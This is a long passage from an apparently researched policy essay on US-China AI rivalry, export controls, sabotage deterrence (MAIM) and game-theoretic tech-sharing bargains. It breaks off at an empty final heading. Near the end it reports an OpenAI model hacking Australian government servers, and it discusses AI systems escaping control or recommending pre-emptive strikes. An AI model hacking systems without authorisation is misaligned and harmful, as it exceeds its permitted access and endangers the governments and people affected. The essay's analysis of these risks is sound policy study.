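This gives a government that is unsure of its rival's intentions a good reason to wait. If it withholds the technology this year, it can still share it next year, but it can't reverse a transfer that turns out to be a mistake. Waiting is safe, however, only if the chance to share remains. If China attacks in the meantime, or concludes that no agreement is possible, the United States will lose that chance permanently too.

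Irreversibility also matters less if China would soon have developed the same technology anyway. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but called this almost irrelevant because the critical years would come by 2030 at the latest. Someone who expects military competition over AI to last for decades has less reason to worry about a transfer that speeds China up by a few years.

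### Would China be deterred or frightened?

The case for a lead depends on what China wants. Dodge and Hochberg believe that China is determined to change the international order, whatever the United States does. They dismiss the Pentagon's claim that the two countries could find a "decent peace" acceptable to both, citing China's planning for an invasion of Taiwan and its evasion of trade agreements. Neither settles the question, because armed forces prepare for wars their governments may never order, and a government that breaks trade rules might well cheat on an AI treaty without wanting a war.

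Smith's argument depends on Chinese leaders being willing to attack Taiwan if they were confident of winning, but able to be deterred by doubt. An American lead wouldn't stop them if they felt compelled to fight whatever the odds, perhaps because Taiwan had declared independence, and it wouldn't be needed to protect Taiwan if they had no intention of attacking. Smith's picture of Xi as ambitious but afraid of defeat is plausible, though it is a judgement about one leader.

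Smith also assumes that Chinese leaders who put off a war will not come to regret the delay. Smith thinks another five or ten years of peace might remove much of the danger. A less aggressive leader might replace Xi, China's ageing population might become less willing to go to war, and India might become strong enough to balance China in Asia. But Xi can also foresee an ageing population and a stronger India. Both would weaken China's position, which, according to the theory of preventive war, is a reason to attack sooner. So a lead can deter an attack this year by lowering China's chance of victory, but it can also increase the pressure to attack if China expects its chances to keep getting worse.

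FDD treats China's alarm as an advantage. It recalls that America's "Star Wars" missile defence research rattled the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and it would welcome China spending hundreds of billions of dollars just to stay in second place. It doesn't consider that an alarmed government might use force instead. Shortly before the first broad chip controls, Fortune (2022) published a warning that such measures could lead Beijing to consider open conflict with Taiwan to secure its chip supplies.

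Some of Amodei's writing would give Chinese leaders reason to be afraid. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei supports helping democracies use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and raises the possibility that people could no longer accept autocracy once AI is powerful. Amodei is writing about how to prevent a global dictatorship, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude from these passages that an American lead threatened the Communist Party's rule as well as its plans for Taiwan.

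### Leading first and sharing later

Supporters of a lead reply that sharing would not make China less hostile. FDD quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, as saying that importing Nvidia chips would not weaken China's determination to innovate independently. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the United States cannot change its adversaries' intentions but can limit their capabilities. Wei's statement is good evidence that chip sales would not make China content to depend on American suppliers, but much weaker evidence about whether China would be more willing to fight if it could not buy the chips.

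Amodei replies that an even race would be dangerous too. If the United States and China were level, neither could slow down to make its systems safe without fearing that the other would pull ahead. Amodei told ChinaTalk that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months on safety and still be ahead. Anthropic thinks that stricter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed while the American advantage is large. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it stands to gain commercially from the controls it recommends. Its argument is more about accidents and loss of control than about a deliberate attack, although a country racing to catch up might field unreliable weapons and start a war by mistake.

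Amodei does not want to withhold AI's benefits from China permanently. In the interview, he proposed renting China access to American models for purposes such as cancer research and energy production. The models would run on the supplier's computers, and the supplier would block requests to design hydrogen bombs or find nuclear submarines. In the long run, he wants every country to have all the uses of AI under some form of international governance, which the United States would negotiate from a position of strength. He said that the plan was not to "crush our adversaries" and that trying to do so probably wouldn't work.

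*Policy on the AI Exponential* develops this into a plan for a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would admit more countries over time, making membership more attractive and exclusion more harmful, until ideally the whole world had joined. Amodei had earlier called such a coalition an "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), considers the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. Current Affairs objects to the strategy's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and says the word "entente" recalls the alliances before the First World War.

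A bigger difficulty is that China would have to reject AI-powered repression to join, and Anthropic describes the Chinese government as already using AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. Beijing could see the offer as a demand that the Party give up some of the methods it uses to stay in power. The promise to share later also faces the commitment problem, which Amodei's good intentions do not solve.

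How much this matters depends on how long China expects the lead to last. In 2025 Amodei thought a gap of more than two years was not feasible. A Chinese government that agreed could wait, and would have little reason to risk a war. But in the favourable scenario in Anthropic's *2028*, the American lead is still growing that year, and *The Adolescence of Technology* warns that a country whose AI builds better AI may become difficult to catch. If Chinese leaders believe those later forecasts, they have much less reason to wait for the United States to share.

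## The argument that withholding invites attack

People who fear that an American lead in AI could cause a war often start from the same forecast as people who want the United States to lead. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, so the United States must get there first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this forecast for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion. It argues that if superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has a strong reason to stop the United States from building it, by force if necessary.

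Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence and China is well behind. Chinese leaders expect superintelligence to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps by letting it destroy China's nuclear forces. The American president promises to respect China's independence, but the Chinese leaders don't see what would hold a later president to that promise. They decide that attacking now, though dangerous, would be better than submitting later.

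Withholding matters most at the start of this chain, because its purpose is to keep China behind. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if one of three conditions held. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese rival to race. China might not know how close the United States was, but the project would need so much electricity, equipment and staff that Chinese intelligence would probably notice. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but that would require a very close race. Amodei wants to use an American lead for safety work, and a race that close would leave no time to spare for it.

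Good security may make an attack more likely. China has no need to attack if it can keep up by stealing American research, but if security prevents the theft, it may decide that force is its only option. Strict security might also concentrate the work in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

This is an argument against racing to superintelligence more than against export controls. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could keep a general technological lead without such a race, and they want both countries to agree not to build superintelligence. They don't propose sharing it. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country then does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 9, the threshold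 would be 50%. So the case for restraint depends heavily on governments believing that even the winner of a race would gain little.

### Would the United States get there alone?

The American lead currently looks too small to frighten China into a war. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months, even though the United States tightened its chip controls over that period. A Chinese government that expects to match each American model within a few months has little reason to attack.

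But a small lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. If that research went twice as fast, a three-month lead would contain as much progress as a six-month lead does now.

The lead, measured in months, would also grow if American companies sped up and Chinese companies didn't. Chip controls could have this effect, because a company needs a lot of computing power to run thousands of AI systems as researchers. But Chinese companies can use AI in their research too. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that gradual progress could give a leader a decisive advantage, because the states falling behind would see it coming and could spy or attack in time, and the gains would probably spread across borders.

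### Would China expect to be dominated?

Even a large lead would frighten China only if its leaders thought the United States could turn it into military dominance. Katzke and Futerman say this would take a very sudden leap in military power and a way to overcome nuclear deterrence. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

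Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that there is about a 70% chance China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. The paper presents evidence on both sides. Chinese intelligence would probably follow American progress closely, and an intelligence explosion lasting months or years would leave time to react. On the other hand, China can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable its missiles might leave dozens of warheads able to retaliate.

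Chinese leaders show little sign of holding this fear now. In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, China's government tells officials to "explore pathways" towards AGI (quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*), but it also promotes robotics and industry-specific models. According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher AI priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so.

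This could change quickly. In a December 2025 interview that ChinaTalk also quotes, the AI policy analyst Dean Ball said he was relieved that the Chinese government did not seem very convinced about AGI, but worried about what would happen if it became convinced late. A government that takes superintelligence seriously five years before it arrives can build more data centres or negotiate. If it becomes convinced only a few months before the United States succeeds, it has far fewer choices, and attacking may be one of them.

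### Could a promise reassure China?

The United States has overthrown foreign governments before, and Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything it could do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage. International pressure would no longer work. Delaney considers one possible guarantee, building American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that the United States would restrict itself that much.

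American writing on the subject is unlikely to reassure Chinese leaders. Katzke and Futerman, for example, point to Amodei's hope for "robust military superiority" that would lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed and its Communist Party lost power.

Even if China fully trusted the American government, it could also fear an American superintelligence because the United States might lose control of it. Delaney notes that such a system could disempower both countries. American promises about how the system would be used would not remove that danger.

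Still, China could doubt the promise and decide that the United States probably wouldn't attack anyway. Delaney argues that even with a decisive advantage, the United States might prefer trade and economic growth to a confrontation with China, especially if a few Chinese missiles could still reach American cities. This would reassure Beijing somewhat, but China's independence would still depend on what the United States chose to do.

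### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the best-known account of what a frightened rival might do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

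Under MAIM, a state would first spy on its rival's AI projects to learn how close they were to success. If alarmed, it might use cyberattacks to spoil a model's training or disable a data centre. Covert physical sabotage could come next, then open missile strikes. Each step would be more likely than the last to start a war. A commenter discussing *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* quotes a passage saying that if milder measures fail, "some leaders may contemplate kinetic attacks on datacenters", meaning attacks with physical weapons.

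The three authors hope the threat alone will be enough. If the United States expects China to wreck any attempt to race ahead, it may not try. Both countries could then develop AI more slowly and together. As Delaney explains, the authors present MAIM both as a description of how states will behave and as a situation worth strengthening. The commenter disliked this mixture and thought the authors kept calling things inevitable because they wanted them to happen.

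Delaney estimates how likely this is to work with China as the saboteur. The first figure is the 70% chance that China would expect to be dominated. If it did, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that the sabotage would work. The same figures give about a 17% chance that China would do this much damage and the United States would not back down, in which case the dispute might stay limited or grow into a war. These are one analyst's rough judgements, and they aren't fully independent, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back.

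### Would sabotage work, and would it stop there?

Defenders of MAIM think data centres are easy targets. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that the largest are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax. Delaney thinks that the United States could respond by spreading training across many sites or building hardened ones, but that this would take time and a lot of money. China might be able to catch up in the meantime.

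Sabotage also only delays the leader. If China destroys a data centre but the United States still has a copy of the model, American engineers can run it elsewhere. A six-month delay would help China a lot if it is three months behind, but much less if it is three years behind. So the countries furthest behind, which have the most to fear from the leader, may gain the least from a brief delay.

Protecting the data centres could deter an attack or make it more violent. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against AI-enabled weapons. If China expected sabotage to fail, it would be less tempted to try. But if American companies had excellent cybersecurity and China was desperate enough to attack anyway, missiles might be its only option. Delaney points out that someone who wanted MAIM to work would avoid the very highest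 level of cybersecurity and put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. American politicians would find that policy hard to defend to voters.

China would also have to decide when to attack. Everyone would notice a nuclear explosion, but there may be no clear moment when an AI project becomes intolerable. The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, without taking any single step that seemed to justify a war. Delaney thinks some uncertainty might deter the United States. Russia doesn't know exactly which of its aircraft a NATO country would shoot down, and is probably more careful as a result. But China would face the same uncertainty about American retaliation. Either government could wrongly believe that its next step was safely below the other's limit.

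It is also unclear whether the fighting would stop after a first attack. Katzke and Futerman think China might risk a limited strike because the United States would also want to avoid nuclear war. They cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A war game is weak evidence, since its players risk nothing and know the subject is an AI race. Delaney notes that nuclear powers have so far avoided major direct wars with one another, and that the United States might see an attack on its data centres as an attack on its whole economy.

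A rough calculation shows how strict the test is. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that the United States will come to dominate them if they do nothing, and a 40% chance that sabotage would prevent it. Sabotage would then reduce the danger of domination from 50% to 30%. If they think a nuclear war would be five times as bad as domination, sabotage is worthwhile only if it adds less than four percentage points to the chance of such a war. A cyberattack might add less than that, but missile strikes on American soil would almost certainly add more.

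The decision to attack is therefore the weakest step in the argument that withholding leads to war. China would have to act on an uncertain forecast, do lasting damage and avoid a catastrophic response. The small American lead also seriously weakens the argument, but AI research could widen that lead quickly, while no foreseeable development would make missile strikes on the United States safe. The step about promises is much stronger. Overall, the evidence makes sabotage fairly plausible and deliberate war much less so, though sabotage could lead to a war that neither country wanted.

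*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a world of mutual sabotage carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and favors an international system that could halt dangerous AI development. Such a system would remove the reason for sabotage, but China and the United States would have to agree to it first.

### If China gets there first

The United States might be the country that attacks. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considers this possibility in CNAS's August 2026 report on AGI. He asks what each government might do if AGI were imminent or already existed, without predicting whether it will arrive. Extracts in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describe how China could pull ahead through a surprise breakthrough. The state left behind might then try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes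 thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option.

Some press accounts presented this as a call for war. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, mocked Stokes for wanting to "simply bomb" Chinese data centres. Wilkins quotes Stokes on what a state that is behind *could* do, but TechRadar says that the United States *should* do it. The report's own recommendations are more careful. Stokes wants Washington to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. Stokes also wants diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

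*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that RAND already runs on AGI crises, in which participants discuss an emergency with someone playing the National Security Advisor. Holding such an exercise does not mean that anyone has decided to attack. This kind of planning may help officials see the dangers of a strike before they are under pressure to order one, but it also makes a strike easier to order.

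Even planning for strikes looks hostile from Beijing. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* describes Stokes's report as evidence that American efforts to contain Chinese technology have moved from "a contest over rules into fantasies of force". Global Times is a combative Communist Party newspaper, and it exaggerates how close the report is to official policy. But Stokes also recommends keeping American technology and resources from helping Chinese AI. A Chinese official who read both recommendations could see chip controls as the first stage of a campaign that might end in bombing.

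The same reasoning makes sharing look risky too. If American chips helped China take the lead, the United States would be the country that was behind and afraid, and it would have to decide whether to trust Chinese promises. Withholding makes this less likely, but it also makes China more afraid.

### Data centres and chip factories as targets

In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. TechRadar reports that the attacks knocked some American military capabilities offline. The strikes show that a government at war will target a private company's data centres, and that ordinary weapons can disable them.

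Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf are poor evidence that fear of superintelligence would start a war. Iran was already fighting the United States, so it did not have to decide whether the data centres were worth going to war over. It also was not trying to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence. Iran hit sites in the Gulf, while China would have to strike the American mainland to stop most American AI development. No country at peace has bombed a nuclear power's data centres because of what it expected their AI to do in future, which would be a closer parallel.

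China could slow American AI without attacking the United States itself, by destroying or blockading chip factories in Taiwan, which is nearby and which China claims as its own territory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, and most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan. Katzke and Futerman include chip factories among the places a rival might attack. The effect would not be immediate, because the United States would keep the chips it already had. Capturing the factories would be of limited help to Chinese AI, since they depend on foreign equipment and on engineers who could leave or refuse to work.

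Apart from any concern about superintelligence, export controls remove one, but only one, of China's reasons not to attack Taiwan. If Chinese companies can buy the best chips made in Taiwan, they lose that supply when a war stops production. But if the controls keep them from buying those chips, the same war would hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones. China would still lose Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and much else, and would suffer all the other harms of a war over Taiwan.

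TSMC's expansion in the United States could also put pressure on China to act sooner. Once the United States can make enough advanced chips at home, blockading Taiwan will no longer slow American AI much, so a Chinese government that wanted to use this threat would have to do so before then. This is the usual logic of preventive war, though it would probably matter only to a government already considering an attack for other reasons.

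A war over Taiwan could also start for reasons unrelated to AI and then spread to AI targets. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over the island. China would no longer have to start a war to attack a data centre, although it would still have to worry about nuclear retaliation.

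## The argument that sharing keeps the peace

If fear of falling behind could drive a state to sabotage or war, one remedy is to make sure it doesn't fall far behind. Suppose the United States gave Chinese researchers each new generation of medical and industrial AI a year after American companies get it. China would stay behind, but its leaders would not expect the gap to become hopeless, so they would have less reason to fight while they still could. They would also know that an attack would end the deliveries.

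How much China would have to lose depends on what it could build without the deal. If Chinese companies could build the same systems at a slightly higher cost, the threat of losing American ones would do little to deter China. The threat would deter China much more if the shared technology were years ahead of anything it could make, but that is also the technology American officials least want to share.

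Some supporters of sharing also want countries that are behind in AI to have a say in the rules for it. A government that helps write the rules has less reason to suspect that others wrote them to hold it back. This may reduce resentment, but it does not narrow the military gap.

### The tech-sharing bargain

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) work out when a leader and a laggard would both keep a sharing agreement that nobody can enforce. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the bargain resembles that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. The draft is labelled "preliminary", and in June 2026 the July 2022 version was still the one on the *International institutions and agreements* page of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Stafford was a researcher.

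In the model, each state has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts ahead by some gap. Enough discoveries produce "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation so much that the game ends. Neither state knows how many discoveries this will take. Each period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research.
2. Both learn whether either has made a discovery, and whether either has caused a failure, such as an accident that harms them both.
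3. Both learn whether either has reached transformative AI. If so, there are no more moves.
4. If not, the state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to give the other. It can give all of it, none of it or anything in between.

Each period of research lowers a state's payoff by 1. Each discovery brings a fixed benefit in every later period, which goes entirely to one state if only it has the discovery and is split equally if both do. When the leader shares a discovery, it therefore loses exactly what the laggard gains. Both states lose the same amount from every failure, whichever of them caused it. Once one state reaches transformative AI first, it gets a benefit and the other takes a loss in every later period.

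Under the tech-sharing bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader stops sharing once it makes the discovery that produces transformative AI.

The threat of a race enforces the deal. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard ever does research, both abandon the deal permanently, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger. The leader accepts the deal because it is then certain to reach transformative AI first and suffers fewer failures. The laggard accepts because it also suffers fewer failures and gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research.

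### Why cash payments can fail where sharing works

The leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But the gap would widen while only the leader did research. Eventually the laggard might be so far behind that it would not bother to race even if the payments stopped, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard would foresee this and resume racing shortly before that point. The leader would foresee that and stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the two states never make a deal. A single large payment would not help, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

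Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to race. The leader has to keep sharing so that the laggard doesn't fall too far behind later.

Stafford and Trager find that sharing isn't always better than cash. In some cases both kinds of deal work, and in others only cash does. Only sharing works when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. If discoveries come slowly, the laggard can expect payments for so long that it has little reason to break the deal.

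Renting out AI resembles paying cash because the recipient gets the benefits of a model without the knowledge needed to build one. Amodei's proposal, for example, would let China use American models for cancer research. China would fall further behind in AI research while it rented, and the United States could end the arrangement once China was no longer a serious competitor.

### How large the gap can be

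It might seem that a big enough lead would always prevent a race. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. A laggard that is far behind may drop out without any deal, or it may accept a deal because it has so little chance of winning. But in some cases only a gap that is neither too small nor too large prevents a race, which they call the Goldilocks effect. Their example uses these numbers:

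| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.95 |
| Chance that a period of research produces a discovery | 0.4 |
| Chance that a discovery reaches transformative AI | 0.1 |
| Total benefit of a discovery, per period | 0.9 |
| Expected cost to each state of the failures one researching state causes, per period | 0.25 |
| Benefit of reaching transformative AI first, per period | 1 |
| Cost of coming second, per period | 4 |

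With these numbers, even a laggard with no chance of winning would do research if it had no deal. A period of research lowers its payoff by 1, plus 0.25 for the failures it can expect to cause. It also gives the laggard a 40% chance of a discovery that brings in 0.45 per period from then on, which is worth 8.55 in present value. The expected gain is therefore about 3.4, well above the expected loss of 1.25.

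The next table gives each state's payoff from keeping the deal and from breaking it, calculated from the same numbers. The payoffs are present values and exclude the benefits of knowledge the states already have. The leader chooses just after a discovery, when refusing to share would widen the gap by one.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader refuses and races |
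|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 |

At a gap of 1, the laggard breaks the deal because its chance of winning is too high to give up. At a gap of 2, both states cooperate. At 3 or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers not to share its discoveries.

The leader is willing to share because it fears losing. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for coming second from 4 to 1, the leader refuses the deal at every gap, even though the laggard would always accept it. If the penalty rises to 8 instead, the only gap at which both cooperate moves from 2 to 3, because at 2 the laggard would rather race than accept certain defeat.

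The outcome also depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. With the example's other numbers, a very distant laggard drops out on its own if a discovery is worth less than about 0.33 per period. Between 0.33 and 0.5, it would keep racing, but the leader would share however far ahead it was, partly to avoid the failures that the laggard's research would cause. Above 0.5, a very large gap no longer prevents a race. AI is valuable to businesses and armed forces long before it is transformative, so higher values seem more realistic. That makes the Hopeless Laggard effect less likely and means that a bargain depends on the gap being the right size.

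Nobody can say whether the gap between the United States and China is the right size, because Stafford and Trager's model measures the gap in discoveries and real estimates are in months. The gap also changes for reasons outside any deal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that closes a fixed fraction of the gap every month by picking up the leader's methods. In Stafford and Trager's example, a leak that reduced the gap from two discoveries to one would give the laggard a reason to break the deal. A government that shared some of its technology would therefore still have to guard the rest.

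### Whether either side could cheat

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. Making much use of its own findings would expose the research, and so would a failure. Sometimes the laggard still gains by cheating, so the leader refuses to share. But if transformative AI is a long way off, or failures are frequent or damaging, the laggard has nothing to gain from secret research and the deal holds even if no one monitors it.

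The leader might also hide its discoveries. To guard against this, the laggard could insist on receiving one discovery at fixed intervals, whatever the leader claimed to have found. This can work, but a leader that went a long time without finding anything could run out of discoveries to share. The laggard would not know whether the leader was cheating or unlucky, and the deal would collapse even though neither had cheated.

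*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that an AI agreement is more stable if breaking it only slightly improves a state's chance of winning and keeping it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe. The tech-sharing bargain meets the first condition fairly well, because a laggard that openly breaks it has to restart its research just as far behind as before. *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that uncertainty and unequal capacities rule out robust cooperation on novel technologies.

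### What changes if a state can attack

In Stafford and Trager's model, states can race but cannot attack each other. The model therefore shows how two states could avoid a race, but not whether that would prevent a war. Stafford and Trager leave conflict and sabotage to future work.

The bargain guarantees that the leader reaches transformative AI first, which takes 25 periods on average in the example. The laggard's expected loss from the leader's victory is 34.5 in present value, and the discoveries it receives in the meantime are worth 35.0, so sharing only just makes up for defeat. But if Chinese leaders expected defeat to end Communist Party rule, it is hard to see how shared technology could make up for that.

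A laggard that could attack would compare an attack with the deal as well as with a race. At a gap of 2, the deal is worth −2.4 to it and a race is worth −4.7. Sharing therefore makes an attack less attractive by 2.3, a little more than the cost of two periods of research. If a strike could reduce the gap from 2 to 1, the laggard would then be in a race worth about 1.7. Even with the deal on offer, it would attack if it expected to lose less than about 4 from the strike and the retaliation. Its losses in a war with a nuclear power would be far greater than that, but then peace would depend mainly on fear of retaliation.

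The laggard would be more tempted to attack as transformative AI came closer. If each discovery had a 50% chance of reaching it instead of 10%, the leader would win after five periods on average, and the same deal would be worth −57 to the laggard. So the bargain weakens as the laggard's motive for preventive war grows.

The threat to resume racing, which enforces the deal, also disappears once one side has won. Nothing in the deal then stops the winner from using transformative AI against the loser. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) considers a hypothetical case in which China promises that, if it develops transformative AI first, it will still let Western states develop their own. For that promise to be believable, the rivals would need what the paper calls unprecedented cooperation on technical safeguards inside some of their most sensitive military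 technology.

The power to attack could also make a bargain easier to reach. A laggard too far behind to race effectively might still be able to sabotage the leader's data centres, and the leader might share to prevent this. That could make a deal possible at a gap of 3 or more, where the leader in the example refuses. But the leader might prefer to sabotage the laggard's research, or threaten to, and share nothing.

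Transfers would also affect who would win a war, but the model assumes that a shared discovery brings the laggard income and no military strength. If it brought both, the leader would be arming a state that might attack it. Powell's result on small concessions suggests that handing over one old discovery at a time limits this danger.

A leader could go further and share transformative AI itself. In Bas and Coe's model, states that can only acquire a decisive technology together have no motive for preventive war. Sharing the AI would reassure a frightened laggard much more than the tech-sharing bargain does, but the leader would have to give up the victory that is its reason for sharing in Stafford and Trager's model.

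### Accidents that could start a war

Sharing might also help prevent a war that neither government chose. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. The Straits Times opinion article *US v China* (2026) cited this as a sign that AI systems could commit hostile acts without a political decision. If an American system did the same to a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese commanders might reasonably assume that Washington had ordered it.

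An AI system could also give its own government bad advice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of a system that misreads intelligence reports as signs of a coming attack and recommends striking first. A state that had already fixed this problem could help its rival avoid it. There is some precedent for such help. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security during the Cold War.

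In the tech-sharing model, the bargain halves the expected number of failures because only one state is experimenting and the laggard receives only technology that the leader has already tested. This result assumes that a design that is safe when the United States uses it is also safe when China does. An AI system for planning air defence might well behave differently when connected to different radars and used by officers with different training.

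*Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a model in which better safety methods can raise the total risk of disaster. Each state chooses when to deploy a risky technology and which version to deploy. A more powerful version improves that state's chance of winning but increases the danger of a disaster for both sides. Better safety methods make any given version less dangerous, but they can also lead a state to deploy a more powerful version that it would otherwise have considered too risky.

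The effect of sharing safety knowledge depends on how hostile the states are. Bitter enemies are willing to deploy dangerous military AI anyway, so safety knowledge is more likely to reduce the risk between them. Between less hostile states, small safety improvements may do more harm than good, though large enough ones still help.

Hostility also determines whether it is dangerous for the laggard to catch up. Catching up raises the risk if the laggard is moderately hostile, because such a laggard tends to wait while it is behind. If the laggard is very hostile and capable, it cuts corners to win while it is behind, so catching up lowers the risk. Stafford and colleagues compare this kind of laggard to a runner who is slightly behind and can win only by cheating. China is a capable rival and relations are poor, so their reasoning gives some support to sharing with China. But nobody has a measure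 of hostility that would show whether the two countries are hostile enough for that reasoning to apply.

Telling a rival how advanced one's own systems are can also either raise or lower the risk of disaster, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). Two states that learn they are far apart have less reason to take chances, but two that learn they are nearly level may have more.

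### China's proposal for a world AI organisation

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, along with an action plan that called for international cooperation and technology sharing. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The founding members include China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* does not include the United States.

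China's government presents the organisation as a way to include countries that the AI race is leaving behind. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes Xi as calling it an answer to the Global South. It also quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who attended the launch, as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), he also objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to putting one country's security above others'. This sounds like a complaint about American export controls.

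Sceptics see an attempt to gain power. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes a push to shape the rules outside the United Nations system. Dodge and Hochberg go further, arguing that China wants international limits on AI because American companies would obey them and Chinese ones would not. They add that because China is behind, it gains from anything that slows everyone else down. They also argue that the new organisation would help spread technology to China and its allies.

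China would gain from a deal because it is behind, but its offer could still be sincere. Any laggard would want to slow the leader down, and in Stafford and Trager's model both states gain from a bargain that works. The charge of cheating is more serious, because secret research by the laggard can make the leader refuse to share.

But an organisation without the United States can hardly slow American companies or give China access to their technology. The published accounts of the founding agreement also don't mention any line of AI development that China would give up. The organisation may well help Malaysia or Kenya train engineers, and it may win China friends, but it isn't a bargain between the leader and the laggard, and it gives China no new stake in peace with the United States.

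### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

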